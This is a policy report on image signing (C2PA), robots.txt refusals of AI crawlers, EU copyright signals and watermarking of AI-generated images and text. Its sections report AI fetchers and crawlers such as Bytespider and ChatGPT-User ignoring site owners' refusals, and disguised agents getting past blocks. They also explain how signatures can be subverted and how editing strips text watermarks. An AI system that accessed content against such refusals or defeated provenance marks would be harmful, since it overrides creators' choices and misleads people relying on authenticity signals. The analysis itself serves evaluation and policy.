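The larger cost for newsrooms is fitting signing into their workflow, and IPTC gives no estimate for it. Staff have to configure the publishing system and the delivery network to keep the manifest, and sign every size of each picture the website produces. A small publisher needs much the same technical work as a large one, so a public grant towards integration would help small newsrooms more than one that paid only for certificates.

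### The cost to people who need to stay anonymous

Signing her pictures may endanger a photographer in a war zone. Products built on the C2PA standard can automatically record where somebody took a picture and details about its creator, Kaye and Dixon (2025) found in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a report from the World Privacy Forum, a US research group. C2PA wants creators to be able to opt in and lets them remove some kinds of data but not others, and companies may build products that override the privacy guidance. In its own study of possible harms, C2PA concedes that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that enforced suppression of speech is a possible consequence.

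A camera's signature can put a photographer at risk even if it doesn't include a name, because each device has its own key. Apple gives this risk as a reason for its separate system, arguing that linking a picture to a particular device or person endangers photographers who work in dangerous conditions.

IPTC's workaround is for a newsroom to sign in place of the source. The newsroom checks the original privately, strips out all the provenance data, and adds a new signed manifest with only what it is willing to vouch for. IPTC recommends this for now because few tools support selective redaction properly. The consultant Paul Reinitz, whom IPTC quotes, concedes that "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." The newsroom's signature gives viewers a reason to believe the picture without knowing the source, but they have to trust the newsroom. Someone filming police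 abuse in a country with no independent press may have nobody to sign for them.

Goedecke thinks the danger to whistleblowers is modest. He expects that they already strip identifying data from their pictures, and signed data is just as easy to remove. He also thinks attribution helps whistleblowers on balance, because it lets them rebut the charge that a picture is AI-generated. But the two points conflict, because a whistleblower who strips the signature to stay safe can't use it to rebut that charge, and loses more if the public comes to distrust unsigned pictures.

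### How much signed work reaches readers

*The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, an annual review by the Content Authenticity Initiative, describes 2025 as a turning point and reports more than 6,000 members. Joining takes far less effort than signing work, so the number of devices that support signing and the number of signed pictures published are better measures of adoption.

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with built-in signing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). By May 2026 Sony listed ten cameras that could sign still images, while Canon had two. Among phones, Goedecke found that only Google's Pixel 10 signed photos by default. Samsung's Galaxy S25 added C2PA data to a picture only if somebody had edited it with AI.

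PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* called Samsung's choice backward because the standard was originally meant to prove that a photo is real. Its writer asked every camera manufacturer why progress was so slow. The manufacturers were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. The article dates from 2025, before the Pixel 10 and Canon's launch, but readers still receive very few signed pictures.

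The best measurement comes from Metawatch, a monthly survey that IPTC began in 2026. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch*, a crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each of 554 major news publishers on a curated list and examines each article's lead picture. In the July run, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a C2PA manifest. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) puts the November 1 figure at 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites in 122 countries, or about 40 images.

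The share more than doubled, but two publishers could account for the whole rise, because one site that started signing all 20 of its sampled pictures would add 0.27 percentage points. Most of the signed pictures were not photographs from cameras that sign their images. Of the 15 signed pictures in July, OpenAI had signed six, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker was among the signers, although a signed photo edited in Photoshop would show Adobe's certificate.

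Metawatch examines pictures after the publisher's software has processed them, so it can't show how many photographers sign. Even ordinary photo metadata, the unsigned captions and credits that cost almost nothing to keep, is rare at that stage. Only 9.9% of the November images had any in IPTC's long-established format, and 377 of the 477 publishers had none. If signed data survived newsroom software at the same rate, signing every news photograph at capture would raise the C2PA figure to only about 10%. That estimate is rough because Metawatch can't always distinguish stripped metadata from metadata that was never added.

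Newsrooms can preserve photo credits when they choose to. In 2019 the image-tracking company IMATAG found no credits in *USA Today*'s pictures, and Metawatch now finds them in 95% of the paper's lead images. At the *Washington Post*, the share fell from 31% to none. IPTC attributes some such losses to the delivery networks that resize images automatically. For news, requiring publishing systems to preserve this data would probably do more at first than requiring the purchase of signing cameras. It would also help photographers whose credits disappear today.

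There is less evidence from outside the news. Goedecke cites FotoForensics, a site where people upload images for analysis. It receives around a dozen signed files a week, or roughly 600 of 900,000 files a year, which is under 0.1%. AI tools made nearly all of the signed files. People upload suspicious pictures there, so the sample doesn't represent the web as a whole.

### Security flaws and the response

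Low adoption would matter less if the signatures that do exist were dependable. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) examined the C2PA specifications, several validators and the conformance programme. They concluded that C2PA doesn't meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

They object to the way C2PA puts the cryptography together, not to the cryptography itself. An attacker can replace a signature's trusted timestamp without a validator detecting it. Validators don't have to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, and two approved validators may give different results for the same file. After the Nikon flaw came to light, Horshack showed that a Z6 III could sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but more than six months later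 one approved validator still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation.

Some of the weaknesses come from attempts to protect privacy. The standard leaves certain parts of a file unprotected so that people can later remove sensitive details such as location, but on Google's Pixel 10 Pro, the researchers could change a photo's location without breaking the signature. C2PA also made the check for withdrawn certificates optional for privacy reasons. The team thinks additional signatures and a different way of publishing withdrawals would protect privacy without these gaps.

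Signed records may also stop passing validation over time. A file from a pilot project by Arizona's secretary of state passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. US federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. An overseer who plans to use signed files as evidence would need to check that they have durable timestamps before storing them.

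The researchers also criticise the conformance programme because it relies largely on what applicants report about their own products and doesn't examine source code. C2PA says that products in the programme meet stringent technical and security requirements. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* lists the application steps as a legal agreement, evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and discussion with the programme's staff. These steps don't include an independent test of the product, which supports the criticism. Passing the programme is some evidence that a maker has thought about security, but regulators shouldn't treat it as an audit.

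C2PA doesn't appear to have published a direct reply. Its engineers adopted some of the team's suggestions in version 2.3 of the specification, in January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. The team found that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of the remaining concerns. IPTC, which promotes the standard, says recent versions have fixed problems found in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps. That requirement doesn't fully address the researchers' objection that someone can swap one timestamp for another.

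Photographers can't repair any of this, because only C2PA can change the specification, and only the camera's maker can update its firmware and ask for compromised certificates to be withdrawn. If camera makers' duty ended at the sale, these tasks would be voluntary, so the duty should include security updates for a stated number of years and independent testing at the maker's expense.

### Whether honest people gain by signing

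Honest creators bear the cost of signing, while a forger can simply leave a picture unsigned. The public might respond by distrusting unsigned work, as IPTC hopes it eventually will. The effect of that depends heavily on how many genuine pictures reach viewers with a signature. If no fake has a valid signature, the chance that an unsigned picture is fake is

P = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

where p is the share of all pictures that are fake and s is the share of genuine pictures that arrive signed. Suppose, for illustration, that one picture in ten is fake.

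| Genuine pictures that arrive signed | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 18.2% |
| 95% | 69.0% |
| 99% | 91.7% |

At about the level of signing that Metawatch finds, a missing signature is no evidence of anything. Even if 95% of genuine pictures were signed, about three in ten unsigned pictures would still be genuine. Many of those would come from the eyewitnesses and freelancers who can't sign, or from sources who removed their data to stay safe.

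Goedecke accepts that signing achieves little until nearly everyone does it. He concludes that every camera and phone should sign by default, which he expects to take years and probably further regulation. He is right that a missing signature doesn't show a picture is fake while only some cameras sign. But someone who needs to prove that one picture is genuine doesn't have to wait for everyone else, because a viewer can check that picture's signature now. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often genuine pictures have valid signatures than fakes do. If one genuine picture in 200 has a valid signature and one fake in 2,000 does, a valid signature multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by ten, for example from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1.

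By the same calculation, forged signatures do more damage while signing is rare. If only one genuine picture in 200 is signed and forgers manage to sign one fake in 200, a signature is worthless as evidence. If half of all genuine pictures were signed, a signature would still multiply the odds that a picture is genuine by 100 at the same rate of forgery. Each camera with weak security therefore harms honest early adopters more than it would harm a later, larger group.

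People whose pictures others have reason to dispute, such as Senator McConnell's office, now have the most to gain from signing. Reuters tested Canon's two cameras before the launch and found that they reliably produced authenticated data. The public broadcaster France Télévisions signs its daily news programme, which gives viewers a way to recognise a doctored copy, whatever cameras the crews used.

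Signing may also increase readers' trust in a publisher. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* reports an online experiment, which IPTC says had 6,000 participants in the United States, Britain and Norway. Greater trust benefits the publisher, but it doesn't mean readers get better at spotting fakes. Readers also have to see the label, and IPTC notes that browsers show C2PA data only if the user installs an extension.

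These gains justify voluntary signing by newsrooms and by photographers whose work others may dispute. They don't justify a legal duty on every creator, which would burden freelancers and at-risk sources the most and wouldn't affect forgers. Camera makers are better placed to bear one, as California has decided, because they can spread the cost over every device they sell. The duty should require them to include signing without a separate fee, let users turn it off, and keep users' names and locations out of the record unless they add them.

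## Asking creators to post refusals that crawlers should obey

Besides signing their work, creators can post a refusal, usually in a website's robots.txt file, that tells crawlers to leave the work alone. Posting one takes time but no money. Its effect depends on whether the people who need it can edit the file and whether the companies that run crawlers obey the refusal.

### How a crawler should read robots.txt

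The photographer who covers the Senate could place this file at the top level of her website:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /clients/
```

A crawler should request this file first, then follow only the rules in the block that names it. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, is listed above a single slash, which stands for every page on the site, so it shouldn't fetch any of them. The same applies to Anthropic's ClaudeBot and to CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, an organisation whose copies of the web many developers train on. A crawler that isn't named should follow the block marked with an asterisk. Googlebot, which feeds Google's search engine, may therefore fetch everything except the folder of client work, so editors can still find the photographer in a search.

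*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google-Extended is a label rather than a crawler, and that it lets a site refuse AI training while Googlebot keeps collecting the site's pages for search.

She can't close the site to every crawler with the asterisk, because it covers search engines too, so she has to name the ones she objects to. Liu and colleagues worked with 24 names connected to AI, from 16 organisations, including three each from OpenAI and Anthropic. The asterisk rule applies to any new crawler until she hears of it and adds its name. Even large publishers struggle to keep up. Dark Visitors, an industry site that tracks crawlers, found in its *2025 Year In Review* that the top 1,000 domains blocked some AI scrapers while allowing others that did the same job.

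A newer kind of line in robots.txt specifies how content may be used instead of naming a crawler. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, adds "search=yes,ai-train=no" to the section for all crawlers when customers let it manage their file. This one line addresses every crawler whose operator has programmed it to read the new wording.

A robots.txt file cannot block a crawler, however it is worded. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formalised it in 2022, but following it is voluntary. If a crawler ignores the file, the web server delivers the pages as usual. A refusal also doesn't affect copies that a crawler took earlier. OpenAI announced GPTBot's name only in August 2023, so nobody could have refused it by name before then.

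### Creators who can't edit the file

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, most of whom earned money from their art, and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of the artists who hadn't heard of it said they would be likely to use it, although 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Among the 38 artists who already knew about the file and had their own website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over its contents. The team recruited through artists' own networks, and over half the respondents lived in North America, so the sample probably overstates how many artists worldwide worry about AI and may also overstate how many know about robots.txt.

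The researchers then looked at 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. More than 78% used one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of one service, Wix, let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists on it had done so. Squarespace offered a button that adds refusals of AI crawlers to the file, and 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had pressed it. Carbonmade, a small portfolio service, automatically refused two AI crawlers for all its customers.

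A host's default setting therefore had far more influence than artists' wishes. A hosting company could, at very little cost, offer a clearly explained switch for refusing AI training, or refuse it unless the customer opts in. Some customers would opt in. Liu and colleagues found shops that seemed to want AI traffic, and TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) reports that rules explicitly admitting GPTBot tripled in a year.

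Creators who post only on social networks have no robots.txt file of their own, so the platform's file applies to everyone who posts there. Some artists in the survey had moved from Instagram to Cara, a platform they thought protected them better. Others shared less work or posted smaller versions of it. Many used Glaze, which alters an image slightly so that a model learns less from it.

Copies on other people's sites are even harder to protect. If a newspaper publishes the photographer's picture, the newspaper's robots.txt applies to that copy and hers doesn't. A refusal inside the image file can travel with it, and IPTC helped create a metadata field for one. But IPTC's Metawatch survey found that few news pictures have any such metadata when readers see them. The photographer's best protection for these copies is probably her contract with the newspaper, which could require it to keep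 her refusal in the file and post one of its own.

### What 130 bots did at one university

Liu and colleagues also tested crawlers, and a team at Duke University studied them using much more traffic. For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) collected logs of about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in February and March 2025. They identified 130 bots that declared themselves by sending a recognisable name with each request.

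For the main experiment, they changed one busy site's robots.txt every two weeks. The original file, which served as the baseline, asked bots to avoid only three addresses. The next version asked them to wait 30 seconds between pages. The third asked most bots to stay within one folder, and the last asked them to stay off the whole site. At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight bots, mainly from search engines.

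The team scored each bot by the share of its behaviour that followed the rule. For the delay, this was the share of gaps between requests that were at least 30 seconds long. For the folder, it was the share of requests to that folder or to robots.txt. Under the full ban, bots could fetch only robots.txt, so a bot that read the file once and then took nine pages would score 10%. The averages give more weight to busier bots.

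| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One folder only | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100.0% |
| AI data scrapers | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| Crawlers for search-engine optimisation | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Headless browsers | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| All types, including others | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. That is true of the overall average, but the data scrapers that collect training material followed the full ban more closely than either milder rule. Individual scrapers still differed widely. GPTBot and ClaudeBot scored 100% under the ban, while Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 3%. ByteDance does not promise to follow robots.txt. Headless browsers, which software runs without a screen or a person, ignored almost all the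 rules.

The score for the delay is high partly because the researchers counted any bot that made a single request as compliant, and because many bots already left 30 seconds between pages before the file included that instruction.

Partial refusals worked worse than the ban for OpenAI's bots. GPTBot kept to the permitted folder in only 30.5% of its requests, and ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, did so in 13.1%. If the same thing happened elsewhere, a photographer who closed her portfolio but left her blog open would get less protection than one who closed everything. The evidence comes from a single site over two weeks, so the pattern needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

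Some apparent disobedience may come from how a crawler interprets the file. Applebot scored 4% under the ban, yet obeyed in the San Diego tests. Apple tells site owners that Applebot follows Googlebot's rules when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. The Duke file named Googlebot but not Applebot, and it allowed Googlebot in.

Kim and colleagues also report that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt. They examined three sites whose restrictions didn't change, divided the logs into periods ranging from 12 hours to a week, and counted a bot as checking only if it read the file in every period. Google's convention is to check every 24 hours. Even with week-long periods, fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers passed. This is a severe test, because a bot that simply stayed away for a week seems to fail it too. The main experiment offers simpler evidence: 15 of 47 bots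 never requested the file during the folder test, and the same number never did during the ban. Someone who posts a refusal today can't assume that every crawler will have read it by next week.

Bots can also lie about their names. The researchers looked for bots that sent at least 90% of their traffic from one network and a little from others, and flagged 18 that impostors may have imitated. Few visits came from unexpected networks, for example 33 of Googlebot's 9,103. But the university already filters out likely impostors, so other sites may receive more of them. The experiment also can't cover bots that give no name. Known bots made 317,532 of the 761,956 recorded visits, and the rest came from a mix of people and undeclared bots.

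### The San Diego crawler tests

Liu and colleagues built two small websites. One refused all crawlers with the asterisk, and the other refused each AI crawler by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's crawler. Bytespider read the file and ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it. Both teams found that a complete refusal usually worked on the crawlers that gather training data for the large American developers.

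In November 2024 the San Diego team also asked chatbots to open the sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products read the file and did not open the sites. Of the 23 crawlers the team then tested that outside companies run for apps in ChatGPT's store, only one obeyed the file. Twenty never requested it, and the other two requested it incorrectly or rarely. A large developer's promise to obey refusals may therefore cover its own crawlers but not the ones its customers reach through its product.

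### Fetchers and disguised browsers

Since those tests, more of the conflict has moved to fetchers, which load a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed the statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt from its documentation, which now says the rules may not apply to visits a user starts. Perplexity takes the same view of its fetcher, and Google says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic states that all three of its bots respect robots.txt.

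OpenAI in effect compares its fetcher to a browser, which doesn't consult robots.txt when somebody clicks a link. A test by TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers and charges AI companies for access, weakens the comparison. For its *State of the AI Bots* (2025), TollBit made a web page with a code that changed every second and asked chatbots to read it. ChatGPT gave different users the same code for about 30 minutes, and Claude kept returning one old copy for more than 16 days. So one person's question can produce a copy that is reused for other people, which is closer to what a crawler does. The products may have changed since. Liu and colleagues add that a fetched page could end up in training data if the developer trains on its users' conversations, and a site owner has no way to check.

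TollBit's figures show refusals failing more often. The share of AI bot requests that went to pages closed by robots.txt rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that by the end of 2025 it was 30%, and 42% for ChatGPT-User. TollBit benefits from alarming numbers because it earns money when publishers decide that robots.txt isn't enough. It also counts every request to a closed page as a breach, whatever the operator's stated policy.

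A change in the mix of bots explains part of the rise. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that TollBit saw training crawls fall by about 15% and fetches for users rise by about 33% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025. As a hypothetical example, suppose training crawlers ignore refusals in 5% of their requests and fetchers in 40%, and fetchers start with a quarter of the traffic. The change in traffic would raise the combined rate from 13.75% to about 17% even if no bot behaved differently. The rest of the rise must come from worse behaviour or from more sites refusing bots whose operators never intended to obey, which adds breaches even if those operators change nothing.

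PPC Land reports a TollBit figure of about 15% for Europe in the first half of 2026. The figure covers identified page fetchers that reached closed pages, so it doesn't mean that the 30% rate has halved. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. A low count doesn't necessarily mean that a fetcher obeyed refusals, because few sites may have named it. Only 9% of European sites had named Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

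On the wider web, training crawlers still make far more requests than live fetchers. In the third quarter of 2026, training crawlers made 47.62% of AI crawler requests on Cloudflare's network and live fetchers made 3.66%, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). TollBit's customers see a different mix because many are publishers, and chatbots need fresh news. National news sites received nearly five live fetches for each training request in mid-2025. The photographer is concerned about training, and the best controlled tests of training crawlers date from early 2025, so a regulator would do well to repeat them every year.

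None of these figures includes software that hides its identity. TollBit describes AI agents that use rented browsers in the cloud. It also describes services that developers pay to fetch pages, some of which advertise that they can get past blocks. Perplexity's Comet browser appears to load pages from the user's own computer, so its visits look like those of someone using Chrome on a home connection. TollBit wants the law to require every automated visitor to identify itself. That would help the photographer only against operators whom a regulator can find and fine, but these include the companies that sell AI browsers to the public.

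### Blocking, charging and who pays

A server can refuse to deliver pages to a bot it recognises. Liu and colleagues estimated that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers this way in October 2024, and hardly any of these sites also named them in robots.txt. Only 5.7% of Cloudflare's customers among the 10,000 sites had turned on its one-click option to block AI bots. The option blocked 17 of the crawler names the researchers tested, but Cloudflare didn't publish the list of crawlers it blocks.

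Since July 2026, Cloudflare customers, including those on the free plan, have been able to set separate rules for crawlers that index pages for search, agents that act for a user, and crawlers that collect training data. *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's announcement by Lee and Becker, also describes new defaults from September 15. For domains that join after that date, Cloudflare blocks training crawlers and agents on pages that carry advertisements. A photographer's portfolio usually has no advertisements, so the default would leave it open, and she would have to change the setting herself.

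Some crawlers, such as Googlebot, collect pages for both search and training. Cloudflare announced that it would block these crawlers for customers who had chosen to block training, unless those customers opted out. This puts pressure on Google to separate its crawlers, but until it does, site owners who keep the block may disappear from Google's search results. Google now also offers publishers an opt-out for AI search. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* that the European Commission has asked publishers whether this opt-out is useful, with answers due by August 28.

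Refusing can cost money even when the tool is free. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land. A large publisher can accept that loss to strengthen its position in negotiations. Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. A freelance photographer would lose traffic without being offered a licensing deal.

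Paid crawling is meant to let smaller sites charge for access too. The site sets a price, and a bot that requests a page receives a "payment required" response instead. Cloudflare began testing this in July 2025. TollBit runs a similar paywall, where bot visits rose by 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025. Those visits include every bot that was shown the price, whether or not its operator paid. Operators can also take the same picture from a site that doesn't charge.

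| Control | Who does the work | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in robots.txt | Site owner, or her host | Site owner, in time and perhaps lost traffic |
| Blocking by a network company | The network company | The network company on free plans; larger customers for finer controls |
| Paid crawling | The company running the paywall | The AI company, if it chooses to pay |
| EU list of recognised refusals | The Commission, rights holders and developers | Taxpayers and the participants, then developers who must read the signals |
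| EU code for general-purpose AI | AI developers that signed | The same developers |

### The EU's attempt to agree on a signal

EU copyright law lets developers copy publicly available works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly objected, for instance in a machine-readable way. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for finding and respecting these objections. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models have promised to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and workable later versions of it, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains. They have also promised to follow other suitable signals that standards bodies adopt or that the parties agree on in a process the Commission runs. The AI Office,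 the Commission's enforcement body, also supervises developers that didn't sign, but it must hold them to the Act rather than to the code's promises.

There is no agreed list of other signals yet. *Copyright & AI* (de Champris, 2026), published in September on a blog linked to the technology industry, reports that the Commission closed its consultation in January 2026 and held a workshop in June, but the participants disagreed and the Commission postponed the next workshop. In October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed standard among the main problems, along with crawlers that don't respect robots.txt. Creative Commons publishes the free licences that many creators use, and its members include people who want their work to circulate.

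De Champris argues that none of the seven signals under discussion is fit for purpose, and objects most to the Creator Assertions Working Group's signal and to TDMRep, which French publishers developed through a community group rather than a formal standards body. De Champris also criticises refusals stored inside a file, because sites routinely strip metadata, people can alter it and it can't reliably show who owns a work. IPTC's figures for news images confirm that sites strip metadata, but when a refusal disappears, this mostly harms the creator who relied on it. Developers have a stronger case on ownership, since a stranger could add a refusal to a picture that its real owner is happy to share. A developer in doubt can leave that copy out of its collection, and will usually lose very little by doing so.

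Relying on robots.txt alone would be cheaper for developers, but it would leave out creators without a website and copies posted on other people's sites. The Commission is finishing a study of a registry of refusals. A photographer would register her refusal once, with a digital fingerprint calculated from the picture, and developers would check the pictures they collect against the registry. The fingerprint would have to match resized and recompressed copies too, which the exact hash in a signed file does not. Creators would do far less work than they do now, and developers considerably more. Someone would also have to check that people register only their own pictures, and a public body would probably have to fund those checks at first.

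The form of a refusal also matters legally. González Otero's *AI and copyright* explains that, in a case about LAION, an image dataset that lists the web addresses of pictures, Hamburg's appeal court made the validity of a machine-readable refusal depend on whether automated systems can act on it. A sentence on the photographer's "About" page might therefore not count, even though two lines in robots.txt would. As long as that is the law, whoever controls the file also controls whether her refusal counts, which is a strong reason to make hosting companies offer a setting for refusing crawlers.

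### What the website can see

Suppose the photographer's server log shows that GPTBot fetched her McConnell portrait after she posted her refusal. OpenAI publishes the network addresses its crawlers use, so she can check whether the visitor really was GPTBot. At the time of the San Diego study, Anthropic and ByteDance did not publish theirs, so a site owner could only guess whether a visitor using one of their crawlers' names was genuine. Publishing the addresses would cost a developer almost nothing.

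Even a genuine entry proves only that the crawler took a copy, not that OpenAI trained a model on it. A developer that used Common Crawl's copy would leave no entry of its own.

A case before the EU's Court of Justice shows the same gap. A Hungarian company, Like Company, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its news articles. In November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the court that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer questions, but that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on them (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Outsiders can compare a chatbot's answers with an article but cannot observe its training.

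Paying publishers for the use of their content also depends on information from AI companies. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare is moving from charging AI companies for each crawl towards paying publishers when an answer uses their content. This matches payment to value better, because a crawler may fetch a page that is never used in an answer. But a network company can count crawls by itself, while it needs information from the AI company to count uses.

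The developer sees both the creator's refusal and the use of her material, so it should do most of the work. It can read the refusal when it crawls the page and record which version it saw alongside its training records. It can also check again before each new training run for refusals posted since the crawl. The creator should only have to state her refusal once, in a form that her host provides, and keep a dated copy in case the developer's record differs from hers.

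## Asking AI developers to mark what their systems generate

The company that runs an AI generator knows that its output is synthetic, while platforms and fact-checkers have to work that out later, often from a compressed copy. The company can record this before anyone else handles the file, and once it has built the marking step, every later output gets a mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for its Claude models in its own products and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A business that builds a product on Claude therefore passes the mark on without doing any extra work.

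### Hiding a signal in a picture

A simple method illustrates the principle. The developer uses a secret number, the key, to generate a pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, then makes each pixel brighter or darker by one step on a 256-step scale, a change too small to see. To check a picture, a detector with the same key multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by the pattern's value at that point and averages the results. The average is close to 0 in an unmarked picture, because the positive and negative values cancel out, and close to 1 in a marked one. In a picture with a million pixels whose brightness typically differs from the average by 50 steps, chance moves the result by only about 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05, so a result of 1 is not a coincidence.

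This method fails once somebody crops or resizes the picture, because the detector can no longer match pixels to values. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a sturdier system from Google DeepMind, in which an encoder adds the signal to the finished picture and a matching decoder looks for it. Because the encoder works after generation, it can mark pictures from any model, including another company's. Every picture passes through it, so it must meet strict limits on visible damage and computing time.

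In Google's own tests, a version of SynthID for partner companies found 99.72% of marked images under the most damaging alterations tried, at a threshold that wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images. The next best method found 83.37%, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Google hasn't published accuracy rates for the public detector.

### Hiding a signal in word choices

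A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, from candidates with different probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", it might choose "overcast" or "grey", and a random number normally determines which. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarking model instead bases the choice on a secret key and the previous few words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the text matches.

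An older design, the green list, uses the key to split the vocabulary into two groups at each step and makes the words in one group more likely. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from the French AI company Mistral, explains that this biases what the model writes, while newer methods keep every probability the same and change only the source of the randomness. The green list's detection score is easier to follow.

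Suppose that half of the suitable words are green wherever the model has a real choice. Unmarked text then picks a green word about half the time. If a passage has N such choices and G of them are green, the score is

z = (G − N/2) / (√N / 2)

which measures how far the count lies above chance, in standard deviations. In an illustration from Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026), 7 of 8 choices match the key in a marked paragraph and 4 of 8 in an ordinary one. The first row of the table scores that marked paragraph, and the other rows use invented figures.

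| Passage | Choices | Green | z | Unmarked texts that score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, marked | 8 | 7 | 2.1 | 1 in 28 |
| Longer, marked | 80 | 56 | 3.6 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Longer, after someone changes a quarter of the words | 80 | 44 | 0.9 | about 1 in 5 |

The short passage has a higher share of green words than the long one but provides much weaker evidence. The last row shows why editing does so much damage. If the key uses the four preceding words, a choice keeps its mark only when that word and the four before it are unchanged. After random changes to a quarter of the words, this is true of 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the choices. About 19 of the 80 choices still match at the original 70% rate, and the other 61 match at the rate expected by chance.

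OpenAI's results for its own text watermark, textGrain, follow the same pattern. With a target of 1% false alarms, its detector found about 80% of marked psychology passages of roughly 150 words and 95% of those twice as long, but changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, which leaves less choice of words. Anthropic gives the example that only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", so a watermark cannot influence the next word. Most computer code is similar, and proofreading leaves too few of Claude's own words to score.

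Even with a 1% rate of false alarms, more than half of the students a detector flags could be innocent. If a teacher checked 1,000 essays of 150 words, ten of them straight from ChatGPT, the detector would find eight of the ten and wrongly flag about ten of the other 990. A correct result also doesn't show that an AI wrote the original text. A human author's article that Claude translated gets a full watermark, because Claude chose every word of the translation.

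### Why developers add signed metadata

An image watermark usually conveys little more than which company's tools were involved. C2PA metadata can record the date and edit history but is easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives these differences as the reason for using both on images.

Combining watermarks with signed metadata helps less with text. Copying a paragraph into an email leaves any metadata behind, since plain text has nowhere to store it. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, assessed watermarks, structural marking, metadata, stored logs and classifiers, and found that none met all the requirements of EU law on its own. If a mark survives editing, a forger can change what the text says while the mark still points to the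 original developer. Signatures resist forgery but are easy to remove. Using both helps, but a forger can still remove the signature and then alter the text.

### What marking costs

No developer seems to have published what it spent on building its marking system. Google has released free code for its text watermark, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain, but a small developer would still have to fit the code into the software that serves its model and keep the key secret. Older models also need extra work. Anthropic warns that on six of them, including Claude Opus 4.5, the text watermark may be unreliable when a customer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

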